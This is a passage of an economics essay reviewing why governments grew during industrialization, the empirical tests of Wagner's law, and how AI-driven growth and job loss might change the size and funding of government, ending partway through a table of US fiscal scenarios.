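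Drago and Laine add that competition between states may prevent voters from choosing generous policies. They draw on research into how military technology has shaped societies. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons gave power to a small elite in chariots. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many foot soldiers, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. If the strongest states of the future need machines more than people, a country that taxes its AI companies to support its citizens could fall behind one that spends the money on more machines.

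How much this matters depends on how rich AI makes everyone. If output grew tenfold, a country could give each citizen today's average income with a tenth of its output, which is a fairly small handicap. Drago and Laine agree that abundance would soften the pressure, but they point out that neither rivalry nor greed has a natural limit. A government in an arms race might be unwilling to give up even a tenth of its output.

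When citizens act may therefore matter more than whether they formally keep the vote. They have the most power while they still have jobs and the army is still human, and they could use that time to create arrangements that later governments would find hard to undo. Norway, for example, had its institutions in place before the oil money arrived. *Position* similarly argues that governments should pass token taxes before they lose the incentive to do so.

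A state's budget can also grow while the state becomes less accountable to its citizens. Suppose taxes on AI companies funded a monthly payment to every citizen, and public spending rose from 40% to 60% of GDP. The spending share would be the same whether or not citizens could still vote the government out. If they could, the arrangement would be something like Norway's. Otherwise it would be closer to Oman's, where clinics improved enormously under a sultan whom citizens could not vote out.

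## Why government grew as countries industrialized, and whether the growth paid

Industrialization is a reason to expect AI to enlarge government only if industrialization itself caused government to grow. While countries were industrializing, they also fought two world wars, gave most adults the vote and built telephone networks. Economists have attributed the growth of government to each of these, and they also disagree about whether the extra spending was worthwhile.

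### Tullock's paradox

Gordon Tullock, a founder of the economic study of politics, reported in a 1995 article (reprinted in Hall and Khoo's *Essays on Government Growth*, 2021) that US federal spending stayed at around 2–3% of national output from 1790 until 1929, except during and just after wars. After 1946 it rose steadily. He saw the same kind of break in Britain, Sweden, Denmark and Italy, though at different dates.

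Governments stayed small for a century or more and then grew several times over within two generations. A factor that stayed constant throughout cannot by itself explain that change. Vote-buying, for example, is not a full explanation, because American politicians wanted votes as much in 1880 as in 1960. Tullock also rejected Wagner's law, which holds that government grows as countries industrialize. The United States of the 1920s was more industrial than the Germany Wagner wrote about in the 1880s, yet its federal government was not growing. Writing for Econlib, Tullock concluded that economists "do not really know why" governments grew.

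Tullock's data cover only central governments, and in nineteenth-century America states and cities paid for most schools, roads and sewers. But total American government spending, including states and cities, was also about the same share of GDP in 1913 as in 1870, so the puzzle remains.

The comparison with industrialization looks weaker over a longer period. In *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure*, Durevall and Henrekson (2010) followed Sweden from 1800 and Britain from 1830. In both countries the government's share of the economy fell for most of the nineteenth century, began to rise only in the 1870s, and was still lower in the early 1910s than before 1850. Part of the fall came from the end of wars, and the Swedish data before 1914 leave out transfers. Even so, lasting growth in Britain's public spending began about a century after its first factories,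 and any account that links the two has to explain the delay.

### War and the ratchet

Governments spend heavily in wartime and often don't cut back all the way afterward. Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom*, found that British government spending rose from 9% of national product in 1890 to 37% in 1955. It peaked around wars and settled at a higher level after each world war. They argued that in quiet times, voters have a fairly fixed idea of how much tax is tolerable, which keeps spending below what governments would like. A major war makes people accept much higher taxes, and by the time it ends they are used to paying them. They called this the displacement effect. They also described an "inspection effect", in which war exposes problems that people had overlooked. For example, bombing in the Second World War forced Britain to replace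 its voluntary hospital services, which led to the National Health Service.

The cost of war, including the debt interest and pensions that continue after the fighting ends, cannot explain most of the rise in government spending to higher plateaus. In *War-Related and Defense Expenditures*, a chapter of the same book, Peacock and Wiseman subtracted debt interest, war pensions, compensation for war damage and all defense spending. By their figures, the remaining civilian spending rose from 4.9% of national product in 1890 to 22.1% in 1955. That rise accounts for about three fifths of the total increase.

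The same figures give less support to the idea that civilian spending grew in jumps. Real civilian spending per person grew about as fast in the decades of peace as across the two world wars. It rose by 3.4% a year from 1890 to 1910, 2.7% from 1910 to 1920, 3.6% from 1920 to 1938 and 4% from 1938 to 1950.

The economic historian Robert Higgs puts more weight on how crises change government powers and public beliefs. In *Government Growth*, he argues that emergency measures remain law after the crisis, as New York City's wartime rent controls did. Many Americans who opposed big government in 1930 had come to support it by 1945, and in 1946 Congress committed the federal government to managing the economy. On this account, a crisis can widen the scope of government long before it affects its size. The Social Security Act passed in 1935, during the Depression, but Higgs dates its major effect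 on federal spending to about two decades later.

Tyler Cowen raised Sweden as a counterexample to Higgs's explanation in *Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government?* (2021), a paper he first wrote in 2009. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a mild depression, yet it built one of the largest governments in the world. This example led the economist Bryan Caplan to give up Higgs's explanation, but he later partly returned to it. In *Cowen and Crisis Reconsidered*, he noted that Swedish government spending jumped by 25 percentage points of national product during the Second World War, compared with 35 points in the United States. The Swedes did not fight, he wrote, "but they were still terrified". Cowen replied in the comments on Econlib (2014) that Swedish spending then fell back to its old trend, whereas a ratchet would have kept it higher. Caplan answered that the trend itself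 had become steeper in the 1930s.

The First World War allows a cleaner comparison, because Sweden's public spending barely rose as a share of GDP. According to figures Higgs reproduces, that share rose between 1913 and 1920 from 12.7% to 26.2% in Britain and from 14.8% to 25% in Germany, but only from 10.4% to 10.9% in Sweden. By 1960 Sweden was spending almost as large a share as Britain. War seems to have made government grow sooner without much changing its eventual size, although Sweden may have copied programs that other countries would not have started without a war.

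Durevall and Henrekson also tested a milder form of the ratchet, in which the state's share rises in recessions and does not fall back in booms. They found no general pattern of this kind. British spending did adjust unevenly after 1948, but this was because it grew quickly in good times. Swedish spending peaked during economic crises in 1982 and 1993 and fell after both.

### Votes for the poor

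Extending the vote to poorer people could have enlarged government by giving power to those who gain from redistribution. *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) turned this old idea into a model that later researchers have used heavily.

People in the model differ only in how productive their work is. The government taxes all earnings at a single rate, *t*, and divides the money equally, so each person receives *t* times average earnings. Anyone who earns less than the average gets back more than they pay. But higher taxes make people work less, and some people with low wages stop working, so average earnings fall as the rate rises.

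A majority vote sets the rate. People with lower earnings always prefer a higher rate, so the outcome depends on the median voter, who has as many voters above them in the income distribution as below. A rate higher than this voter wants would lose to the votes of everyone at or above the middle, and a lower rate would lose to everyone at or below it. The median voter, whose earnings are *y*, wants to raise the rate until

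average earnings + *t* × (change in average earnings as *t* rises) = *y*

The left side is what each person gains from a small increase in the tax rate, after allowing for the revenue lost as people work less. The right side is what the increase costs the median voter.

Suppose that everyone's earnings fall in proportion to the tax rate, so that a 20% tax makes people earn 20% less than they would untaxed. The equation then gives these results:

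| Median earnings as a share of average earnings | Tax rate the median voter chooses |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 0% | 50% |

The tax rate never goes above 50%, even if the deciding voter earns nothing, because a higher rate would raise less money. In real countries a few very high incomes pull the average above the median, so the model predicts some redistribution wherever everyone can vote. If only the rich can vote, the deciding voter earns more than average and chooses no tax. Government in the model therefore grows when poorer people gain the vote, or when the median voter's income falls further behind the average.

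The evidence for the model is mixed. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* tested it on US states from 1979 to 1991 and found little support, whereas Meltzer and Richard's own test (1983) supported it. Luo (2021), in *Inequality and the size of US state government*, also reports that state data contradict the prediction that inequality enlarges government. But *On the Size of US Government* fits a version of the model to the postwar United States and predicts total transfers of about the right size. The effect may be harder to find in state data because high earners can move to another state more easily than to another country.

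Cowen objects to the idea that government grew because poorer people gained the vote. Most Western countries were fully democratic by the 1920s, but most of the growth came later, and Bismarck's Germany began its welfare programs before it was a democracy. Government also grew in Spain under the dictator Francisco Franco. And if government had grown because the poor outvoted the rich, white male property owners today should want a tiny government, but they do not.

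The Spanish example is weaker than it looks, because Spain's government was still small by Western European standards when Franco died in 1975 and grew quickly under the democracy that followed. Meltzer and Richard also have an answer about timing. Public pensions encourage people to retire, which adds to the number of voters who gain from taxes on wages.

Cowen's point about property owners is harder to answer, and it fits how governments spend money. Tullock noted that most American transfers go to people who are relatively well off. Durevall and Henrekson cite an estimate that 75% of redistributive transfers in Sweden move money between stages of the same person's life. Middle-class voters are mostly buying pensions and insurance for themselves, a motive the model leaves out.

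The economic historian Peter Lindert found a pattern closer to this one. According to Durevall and Henrekson's description of his results, social spending after 1960 grew with the share of old people, up to a point. It also grew more where middle incomes were close to low incomes and far below high incomes. This may be because voters support benefits more readily when they can imagine needing them.

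### Beliefs and Bismarck's programs

Higgs points out that socialist and Progressive ideas gained ground from the mid-nineteenth century and began to lose it only in the 1970s. These dates fit the record of government spending fairly well, including its leveling off after 1980, which most other explanations don't account for. Cowen accepts that beliefs mattered but thinks they partly reflected social conditions, so something else must explain why intellectuals found a larger audience for big government when they did.

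Tullock's tentative answer was "Bismarckism". In the 1880s Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, set up compulsory accident, sickness and old-age insurance to win workers away from revolutionary socialism. By 1914 most of Western Europe had similar programs, and the United States followed in 1935. Tullock thought such programs tend to grow once they exist. Pensions impose their largest net cost on children, who cannot vote, and a payroll tax split between worker and employer makes workers think they pay only half. The explanation applies to dictatorships as well as democracies, and it fits the fact that transfers account for most of the growth in spending since 1960. Tullock admitted that it suited his political views and that he had not proved it. It does not explain why the growth slowed sharply after 1980.

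### Crowding, smoke and trade

Wagner thought government grew because crowded industrial societies create more conflicts, and this explanation has modern supporters. The economist Arnold Kling argues in an Econlib post that city life creates externalities and makes providing water, sewage and roads a much larger task, while long-distance trade needs someone to enforce common standards. Higgs similarly lists paved streets, lighting, sewers and clean water among the new demands on government.

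The harms of industrialization began long before public spending rose. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, cite research suggesting that coal use explains a third of the extra deaths in British cities in the nineteenth century. Evidence given to Parliament and published in 1837 described factory machines stripping the skin and muscle from children's hands. Public spending was shrinking as a share of the British economy at the time. Factory laws expanded the scope of government before its size grew. The harms alone did not produce a larger budget, because city dwellers also needed votes, officials and a way to collect the money.

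Crowding explains the later growth of government even less well. Sewers and street lights cost little compared with pensions, and rich countries had mostly built their cities by 1960, when government began to grow fastest.

Trade might also lead people to want the state to protect them from shocks in world markets. The economist Dani Rodrik suggested this in 1998 to explain why more open economies have bigger governments. Cowen accepts the pattern and gives the example of Canada, which trades more than the United States and has a larger government.

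Openness to trade explains differences between countries better than it explains change over time. Governments grew in the 1930s while world trade was collapsing. Between 1990 and 2006, Sweden's exports and imports rose from 60% to 94% of its GDP, yet its government's share of the economy fell. Durevall and Henrekson conclude that openness cannot account for such reversals. This does not refute the broader idea that insecurity creates demand for public insurance, because trade is only one source of insecurity.

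### Cowen's technology argument

Cowen's own explanation is that governments stayed small until technology allowed them to grow. Between about 1880 and 1940, railways, cars and telephones let officials travel anywhere in a country and report to the capital the same day. Radio let leaders speak to the whole nation, so people began to look to the national government. Factories could not move away from a tax collector, and firms with payrolls and written accounts were much easier to tax than farmers who ate what they grew. Even basic record-keeping was new, since the British government did not organize its papers into files until 1868.

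He asks readers to imagine a modern country without cars, trucks, planes, telephones, television, radio or railways. Its ruler might be a petty tyrant, but could hardly collect 40–50% of GDP or affect everyone's life every day. Ancient empires faced this limit. Crossing the Persian Empire took a traveler more than two months, so its rulers demanded tribute and obedience and left most other things alone.

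The thought experiment shows that a large modern state needs modern technology, but not that the technology caused such states to arise. A country without railways would also be poorer, and its people might want less from government for that reason. Cowen accepts that he has described necessary conditions rather than sufficient ones.

His best supporting evidence is that private companies grew too. American railways expanded from 7,365 miles of track in 1849 to 253,152 in 1919, and the companies that ran them were the first large firms. U.S. Steel, which bankers assembled in 1901, had 168,000 workers and soon earned more in a year than the US Treasury collected. Wars and elections could explain why government grew, but not why companies grew in the same period. The research on nineteenth-century American officials that Samuel Hammond cites also supports this explanation, because the federal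 bureaucracy grew as railways and telegraphs made distant staff easier to monitor.

The timing fits Cowen's argument less well than he suggests. The United States had a national rail network, telegraphs and giant corporations by 1901, but its government's spending share had barely changed by 1913. Cowen expects governments to adopt technology several decades after firms do, which would explain that delay but not why spending leveled off after 1980, when computers were making record-keeping and communication far cheaper.

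### Why the cause matters for AI

Cowen's explanation is about supply, or what governments are able to do, while the explanations based on votes, insecurity and crowding are about demand, or what people want from government. Cowen thinks the demand was there all along. In the Marginal Revolution post *Arnold Kling on the growth in government*, he says that American government grew as soon as it had the technology.

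If governments were once small because they lacked the means to do more, AI would enlarge them wherever officials still cannot do what voters or rulers want, even if AI harmed nobody. It would probably affect budgets most in countries with weak tax collection. Cowen contrasts Haiti, whose government accounts for less than 10% of consumption, with Botswana, where better institutions and technology support a government of about 40% of GDP. In rich countries, a lack of means seems to have limited spending little since 1980, so AI might expand surveillance and enforcement there more than budgets, which would widen the scope of government.

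A supply-side cause could also work in reverse, because AI that replaced employees would shrink the payrolls that make taxes easy to collect.

If demand limited the size of government, AI would enlarge it only by making people want more from it, for instance because they had lost their jobs or feared losing them. Government would then grow after the disruption, mostly through transfers, even if administration became no cheaper. If AI raised incomes and left jobs secure, government would not grow for this reason, though richer voters might still choose to buy more public services.

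In their chapter of Hall and Khoo's book, Gary Becker and Casey Mulligan suggest a way to tell the causes apart. In the simplest version of their model, cheaper tax collection enlarges budgets but not regulation, while both grow when the people who benefit from government gain political power. They found that American regulation grew between 1890 and 1990, though more slowly than tax revenue. They concluded that the growing power of beneficiaries, especially the elderly, was an important cause, and that better tax collection probably helped. The result is tentative because regulation is hard to measure. By page count, for example, federal regulation grew much faster than the spending share after 1950.

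### Whether the growth paid

Even if voters wanted larger government, it may not have been good for them. Caplan makes this point about Cowen's argument in *Highlights from "Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government?"*, writing that if better transport led people to consume more cyanide, that would not make cyanide part of a healthy breakfast.

Vito Tanzi and Ludger Schuknecht, who compiled much of the long-run spending data, compared the growth of government with measures such as life expectancy, infant mortality and schooling. They found that until about 1960, these measures improved a great deal as governments grew. Spending then increased much more but brought smaller gains, and by the 1990s rich countries with small governments did about as well on most measures as those with large ones. Tanzi and Schuknecht concluded that many governments could spend much less without harming their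 citizens.

Their comparison is good evidence that early spending on schools, clean water and basic health care did more per dollar than later spending. But some slowdown in progress was inevitable, because a country where nearly every child survives and learns to read has little room to improve on those measures. Most of the later money also went to pensions and insurance, whose main purpose is to protect people from poverty and sudden losses. A worker who never becomes unemployed still benefits from knowing that help is available, and life expectancy figures don't measure that benefit.

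In *Growing Public* (2004), Lindert found no clear sign that countries with large welfare states had grown more slowly than others. He argued that high-tax countries had designed their taxes and benefits to limit the damage to work and investment that economists had expected. For example, they rely heavily on broad consumption taxes and tend to tax capital more lightly. Durevall and Henrekson call his claim that the welfare state has been "a free lunch" controversial.

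A related comparison supports his emphasis on design. Kenworthy's *The Good Society* compares government spending in rich countries with the World Bank's 2015 ratings of how easy it is to do business there. The correlation is −0.35, so spending accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in ratings. Italy, Belgium and France spend heavily and have low ratings, but Denmark, Finland and Sweden also spend heavily and rate quite well.

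Such comparisons cannot prove that large governments are harmless. Countries with honest officials and productive workers can afford bigger welfare states, so their strengths may hide the harm done by high taxes. Governments also cut back when the harm becomes obvious. By the mid-1970s, according to Durevall and Henrekson, many observers thought that high spending was weakening incentives in Sweden and Britain. Sweden later cut its public spending by almost 10 percentage points of GDP while incomes grew quickly. But Sweden also deregulated many markets in those years, so the cuts may not have caused the growth.

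The evidence supports Tanzi and Schuknecht on diminishing returns and Lindert on the importance of design, but neither finding establishes how large a government should be. The findings do suggest that if AI leads government to expand, the form of the expansion will matter more than its size. A broad tax that pays for insurance against job loss could do little harm to growth, whereas a levy like the share-matching rule in Sanders's bill could discourage good investments and raise less money.

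### Which causes AI could set in motion again

Government grew for several reasons, and no single one explains the whole record. Railways, payrolls and filing systems made a large state possible, and much of the demand for it came from voters who wanted pensions and insurance. The world wars made taxes rise sooner in the countries that fought. Crowding and pollution added more to regulation than to budgets.

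Countries where every adult can already vote cannot extend the vote again, but the gap between the median voter's income and the average could still widen. If AI did most of the work and its owners received most of the income, median earnings might fall from 80% of the average to 20%, and the tax rate in the example above would rise from 17% to 44%. Taxing the owners would not make machines work shorter hours, so redistribution might go further than in the model, unless investment moved abroad. The model's predictions failed in US states, which is a reason not to rely on these numbers.

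Insecurity is a more dependable cause of government growth, because it fits the middle-class programs that governments have built. Lindert's results suggest that support for public insurance is strongest when middle-class people can imagine needing it, and AI could threaten the jobs of lawyers and accountants as well as clerks.

A disaster involving AI could, like past wars, make people accept taxes and controls they would otherwise reject. Sweden's spending in the Second World War suggests that a frightened country can react strongly to a disaster elsewhere. It also suggests that an emergency budget is more likely to be temporary than permanent, although Higgs's examples show that emergency powers can remain law.

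Governments might respond slowly to harms alone, as Britain did early in its industrialization, but they now have agencies and benefit programs that did not exist then. Vickers and Ziebarth observe that US disability insurance grew as manufacturing jobs disappeared, although Congress had not designed it for that purpose. If AI put many people out of work, unemployment and disability payments would start to rise before legislators passed any new laws.

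## Whether government's share rises with income: the tests of Wagner's law

Economists can test Wagner's law without agreeing on why government grew, by checking whether government spending rises faster than income as a country gets richer. If it always did, we could use a forecast of how rich AI will make people to predict how large their governments will become. The tests support the law best for the period from about 1860 to the mid-1970s, and much less for rich countries since then.

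### The law as an equation

The law is easiest to test in this form:

*G* = *a* × *Y*ᵉ

Here *G* is government spending, *Y* is national income and *a* is a constant. The exponent *e* is the income elasticity of public spending, the percentage by which spending rises when income rises by 1%. Dividing both sides by *Y* gives government's share of the economy:

*G*/*Y* = *a* × *Y*ᵉ⁻¹

The share rises with income if *e* is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Suppose a government spends 40% of GDP and *e* is 1.1. If income doubles, spending grows by a factor of 2^1.1, or about 2.14, so the share rises to about 43%. The table shows the results for other elasticities.

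| Elasticity (*e*) | Share after income doubles | Share after income rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37% | 32% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1.03 | 41% | 43% |
| 1.1 | 43% | 50% |
| 1.3 | 49% | 80% |

If income doubles, government's share of GDP ends up six points higher with an elasticity of 1.1 than with one of 0.9. If income rises tenfold, the gap is 18 points, the difference between a government smaller than America's today and one about as large as Germany's. Even with an elasticity of 0.9, though, a tenfold rise in income would increase government spending almost eightfold.

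*Increasing Public Expenditures* (Lamartina and Zaghini 2008) distinguishes a loose version of the law, in which spending and income rise together, from a strict one, in which spending grows faster than income (an elasticity above 1). A government that always spent 40% of GDP would satisfy the loose version, and so would many governments whose share was shrinking. Only the strict version implies a larger government in the usual sense of a rising share of GDP.

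### Five versions that can disagree

Wagner never wrote his law as an equation, so researchers mostly use five versions that other economists proposed between 1961 and 1980. They usually take logarithms of all the quantities, so the coefficient they estimate is an elasticity.

| Version | What it compares | The law holds if the coefficient is above |
|---|---|---|
| Peacock–Wiseman | Total spending with GDP | 1 |
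| Mann | Spending share with GDP | 0 |
| Gupta | Spending per person with GDP per person | 1 |
| Musgrave | Spending share with GDP per person | 0 |
| Goffman | Total spending with GDP per person | 1 |

Some of these versions differ only in presentation. Because the share is spending divided by income, Mann's coefficient is Peacock and Wiseman's minus one, and Musgrave's is Gupta's minus one. For example, *Testing the validity of Wagner's law in four income groups* (Hossain, Toufique and colleagues, 2024) reports the same result as 0.69 in Gupta's version and −0.31 in Musgrave's.

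Population growth causes the real disagreements. Suppose a country's population grows by 1% a year, its income per person grows by 2%, and its government always spends the same share of GDP. Total spending then grows by about 3% a year. Goffman's version divides that 3% by the 2% growth in income per person and gives an elasticity of 1.5, so the country passes the test even though its government's share has not changed. Wagner was writing about societies becoming richer, not just more populous, so the Gupta and Musgrave versions fit his argument best.

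In Turkish data, support for Wagner's law can depend on which version is tested. Balkı and Göksu (2025), in *The Relationship between Public Expenditures and Economic Growth*, applied all five versions to data for 1950–2020. The law held in the Peacock–Wiseman and Mann versions and failed in the other three. They also list 19 earlier studies of Turkey, of which 11 supported the law and eight did not.

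Part of their split result comes from how they set up the tests. They took logarithms of total spending and GDP but left the per-person figures as amounts of money. In Gupta's version, a coefficient above 1 therefore means that government spends more than one extra lira for each extra lira of income, which hardly any government could do for long. Turkey's government has recently spent about 22% of GDP, so its share would rise if it spent more than 22% of each extra lira of income.

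### Statistical traps

Until the early 1990s, nearly all tests supported Wagner's law. Durevall and Henrekson tallied more than 40 studies published after that. About 35% supported the law outright, about 35% found no evidence for it, and the rest supported it only for some kinds of spending or after allowing for other influences.

The change came partly because economists became more careful about trends. If a child's height and the price of coffee both rise for 15 years, a simple statistical test will show a close relationship between them. Government spending and national income have both risen for most of the past two centuries, so they would look related even if neither affected the other.

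Since the 1990s, researchers have usually dealt with this by testing for cointegration. They estimate the equation, calculate how far actual spending was from the predicted level each year, and check whether the gaps tend to close. If spending keeps drifting away from the prediction, the apparent relationship was probably a coincidence.

A country can pass a cointegration test without obeying Wagner's law. If a government always spent 40% of GDP, the gaps would be zero every year, but the elasticity would be 1. Gallegati and Tamberi, in *Long wave patterns of absolute and relative government expenditure growth*, add that both spending and income have grown more slowly in rich countries since the 1970s. Two series that slow down together can easily pass the test, whatever happens to government's share. A country can also fail the test because the sample is short or the relationship changed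 partway through.

Causation can also run from spending to income. GDP includes government purchases, so hiring more teachers raises GDP at once. Spending may also shorten a recession, or make people more productive later if it pays for good roads and schools. Income and government spending could therefore be strongly correlated even if people did not want more government as they grew richer.

Short-run booms and recessions bias the estimates the other way. Suppose GDP is $1,000 billion and the government has budgeted $400 billion. If an unexpected boom raises GDP to $1,050 billion, government's share falls from 40% to 38% even though spending hasn't changed. If a recession instead lowers GDP to $950 billion and adds $10 billion to unemployment benefits, the share rises to 43%. A study covering only two or three decades may mostly reflect these swings and find that growth lowers government's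 share, even if voters would choose a larger share after 50 years of rising incomes.

### Sweden and Britain over two centuries

Longer records reduce that last problem. Durevall and Henrekson used such records for Sweden and Britain, with data up to 2006, to test Musgrave's version of the law. Adding one to their coefficients gives the elasticity of spending.

Before the 1860s, government spending per person fell slightly as incomes rose, with an elasticity of about −0.15 in Sweden and −0.36 in Britain, so government's share fell quickly. From the 1860s to 1913 the elasticity was 1.17 in Sweden, where the evidence is weak, and 1.86 in Britain. The law also held in both countries from 1920 until the early 1970s. After that the elasticity dropped to 0.96 in Sweden and 0.93 in Britain, and the statistical relationship between spending and income broke down.

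The British elasticity of 1.86 describes a small change. Between 1870 and 1913, public spending rose from 9.4% to 12.7% of GDP, while income per person grew by only about 0.8% a year, or roughly 40% in total. Spending started so low that a rise of three points of GDP was enough to produce a high elasticity.

The economist Les Oxley had earlier found that the law held in Britain for 1870–1913. Durevall and Henrekson object that Oxley chose a favorable period, partly because its economic growth was supposed to be rapid. But British income per person had grown slightly faster between 1831 and 1869, at 0.9% a year, while government's share was shrinking. So income growth alone cannot explain why the share began to rise. Durevall and Henrekson link the later rise to the creation of the modern public sector, including public schooling and health care.

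One defense of Wagner's law is that it should apply only once a country has begun to modernize. Durevall and Henrekson accept this defense for Sweden before about 1865. It does not explain the law's failure in Britain, which had begun modernizing several decades earlier.

They also tested whether changes in the population's age explain the breakdown after the early 1970s. Governments spend heavily on children and old people, so they added the ratio of people under 20 or over 64 to people aged 20 to 64. This ratio fell in both countries at about the time government's share stopped growing. With the ratio included, spending and income had a stable relationship from 1920 to 2006, with elasticities of 1.73 in Sweden and 1.56 in Britain. On this reading, richer Swedes and Britons still wanted government to take a larger share, but having fewer dependents hid the effect.

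The result needs some caution because Durevall and Henrekson chose the age limits partly for how well they fit the data. They report that counting children only up to 14 works better for the 1950s and worse for the 1990s. They also do not treat the result as support for Wagner's law, since Wagner expected the share to rise with income whatever the population's age. The result still matters for forecasts because, if populations age, spending on pensions and health care can raise government's share even when incomes do not grow.

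Gallegati and Tamberi find a similar pattern in 17 rich countries between 1870 and 2013. Government's share rose with income per person in all 17 before the Second World War, and in 16 after 1955, though usually much less steeply. After 1980 the share fell as income rose in 12 of the 17, including the United States, France and Sweden.

Their early estimates are less convincing than the agreement among countries suggests. The relationship passed a cointegration test in only seven of the 17 countries before the war. The estimate for Australia implies that a 10% rise in income enlarged government's share by more than 40%, so it probably reflects something else, such as preparations for war. Gallegati and Tamberi found three waves of growth in government's share, one before each world war and one from the 1960s to the mid-1970s. GDP growth was much steadier, so it doesn't explain the timing of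 these waves well.

### Rich countries since 1970

Lamartina and Zaghini's study provides some of the strongest evidence for the law in recent decades. They used data on 23 OECD countries from 1970 to 2006 and assumed that all shared one long-run elasticity, but let each adjust toward it at its own speed. They estimated an elasticity of 1.03, with a margin of error small enough to rule out exactly 1.

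Adding more recent years lowered the estimate from 1.30, for the first 20 years alone, to 1.03. For it to drop that far, spending must have grown more slowly than income for much of the later period. Every G7 country had a lower spending share in 2006 than at its peak.

Inflation also affects the main estimate, because Lamartina and Zaghini did not adjust spending or income for it. Inflation raises both by about the same percentage, which pulls the elasticity toward 1. With inflation removed, the estimate was 1.09. For the main estimate, they also compared total spending with income per person, as Goffman did. When they used total GDP instead, still without adjusting for inflation, the estimate was 1.02.

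When Lamartina and Zaghini estimated each country separately, the elasticity ranged from 0.74 in Belgium to 1.54 in Ireland. It was also high in Greece (1.40), Spain (1.25) and Portugal (1.10). They conclude that government grows fastest relative to income in countries that are catching up with richer ones. That fits Wagner's reasoning, but Greece, Spain and Portugal also became democracies in the 1970s. Their new governments might have built welfare states even if incomes had grown more slowly.

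Several researchers have focused on the direction of causation. Trofimov (2023), in *Wagner's hypothesis in Europe*, examined total spending and ten categories of it in 28 European countries from 1995 to 2018. In most cases, either changes in output came before changes in spending or each helped to predict the other. He found little sign that spending alone drove output. Trofimov counts this as support for Wagner, but his tests show only whether a link exists and which way it runs. A government that adjusted its budget every year to keep spending at 40% of GDP would pass these tests even though its share never grew.

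Cevik and Dominguez (2026), in *Wagner in the Balkans?*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, tried to isolate the effect of income on government spending using European data from 1990 to 2024. They used an instrument, a variable that should affect a government's spending only by changing the country's income. Their instrument was growth in the country's trading partners, weighted by how much it trades with each. If Germany's economy booms, for instance, Austrian exporters earn more, but Austria's budget did not cause the boom.

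Cevik and Dominguez found no evidence that rising income systematically increased government spending. Faster growth was associated with modest declines in spending, mainly in day-to-day spending rather than investment, and the declines were larger in countries with high debt. They suggest that debt and fiscal rules now shape budgets more than income does.

This is better evidence on causation than a simple correlation, but it may reflect good and bad years more than lasting prosperity. A boom among trading partners lowers spending relative to GDP almost automatically, for the reasons in the $1,000 billion example. The instrument is also imperfect because large shocks hit many countries at once. In 2020, the pandemic shrank the economies of Austria's trading partners and led the Austrian government to spend more, regardless of what happened to Austrian exports.

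### Poorer countries and kinds of spending

If the law mainly describes countries that are still developing, the evidence for it should be stronger in poorer countries, but the findings are mixed. Jalles (2019), in *Wagner's law and governments' functions*, studied 61 advanced and emerging economies from 1995 to 2015. The law seemed to hold more often in advanced economies when he pooled the countries, but more often in emerging ones when he examined each country separately. The results also depended on the category of spending and the version of the law. Overall, he judged the law to be "more the exception than the norm".

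Hossain and colleagues rejected all five versions of Wagner's law using 1991–2018 data from 20 countries, five from each of the World Bank's four income groups. In the Peacock–Wiseman version, they estimated that a 1% rise in GDP increased government spending by only 0.44%.

That figure assumes government revenue and trade stay the same. But a growing economy normally brings in more tax, which is the main way governments pay for more spending, so holding revenue fixed removes much of the effect Wagner described. Hossain and colleagues also estimated that a 1% rise in revenue increased spending by 0.65%, and a 1% rise in trade by 0.01%. If revenue and trade grew in step with GDP, the three effects would add up to an elasticity of 1.10. Their data may therefore support the law slightly, although they concluded the opposite.

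When Balkı and Göksu separated Turkish government spending by type, they found support for the law in transfers but not in day-to-day spending or public investment. About three quarters of Turkish transfers in the last decade of their data were social. Rich countries' budgets also grew mainly through social spending after 1960, so as societies get richer, they may want to spend a larger share of their income on pensions and insurance but not on roads or offices.

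### Incomes far beyond the historical range

AI could make people several times richer than anyone in these studies, so using the estimates means extending them far beyond the data, which magnifies small differences between them. Lamartina and Zaghini's estimates for the full group of countries range from 1.02 to 1.15, depending on how they set up their tests. Starting from a share of 40%, a tenfold rise in income would take government to 42% of GDP at the lower figure and 56% at the higher one. The choice of method matters more here than the margin of error around any single estimate.

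An elasticity above 1 also cannot last forever. At an elasticity of 1.3, government spending that started at 40% of GDP would reach 100% once income had risen about 21-fold. Transfers could in principle push spending past 100%, but Lamartina and Zaghini themselves call such an explosive path implausible. Since about 1870, government's share in rich countries has roughly quadrupled while income per person has risen about tenfold or more. Another quadrupling would take a 40% share to 160%. The elasticity therefore had to fall eventually, and in most rich countries it seems to have fallen already.

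Cevik and Dominguez argue that the law is best understood as a pattern that accompanied the change from farming to industry, not as a rule for all countries and periods. On this view, AI could start a similar rise in government's share if it changed economies as much as industry did. But in Britain the pattern appeared only decades after industrialization began, once government took on new tasks such as schooling.

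For a rich country today, an elasticity close to 1 is a reasonable starting assumption, though the evidence does not settle whether it is slightly above or below 1. Higher income alone is therefore a weak reason to expect AI to enlarge government's share by much. A large increase would more likely come from something that accompanies the growth, such as job insecurity. None of these studies measures how people vote when most of a country's income comes from machines.

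## What faster growth from AI would do to public budgets

If Congress left tax and spending laws alone, faster growth from AI would make the US federal government smaller relative to the economy. Spending on many federal programs rises with prices or the number of people who qualify, so it would grow more slowly than the economy during a boom. But AI could also put people out of work and shrink the share of income that goes to wages, and taxes on wages supply most federal revenue. Either change would give Congress reasons to rewrite the law.

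### Four scenarios for the United States

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner estimate how AI could affect federal debt over 30 years. They start from projections by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which assumes only a small boost from AI and expects debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. In each of their scenarios, total factor productivity grows faster than the 1.1% a year that the CBO expects. Total factor productivity is the output that businesses get from a given amount of labor and equipment.

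| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Effect on jobs | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with CBO projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to current income | 39% of GDP lower |
| Unequal gains | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth, through wages and capital | 49% of GDP lower |
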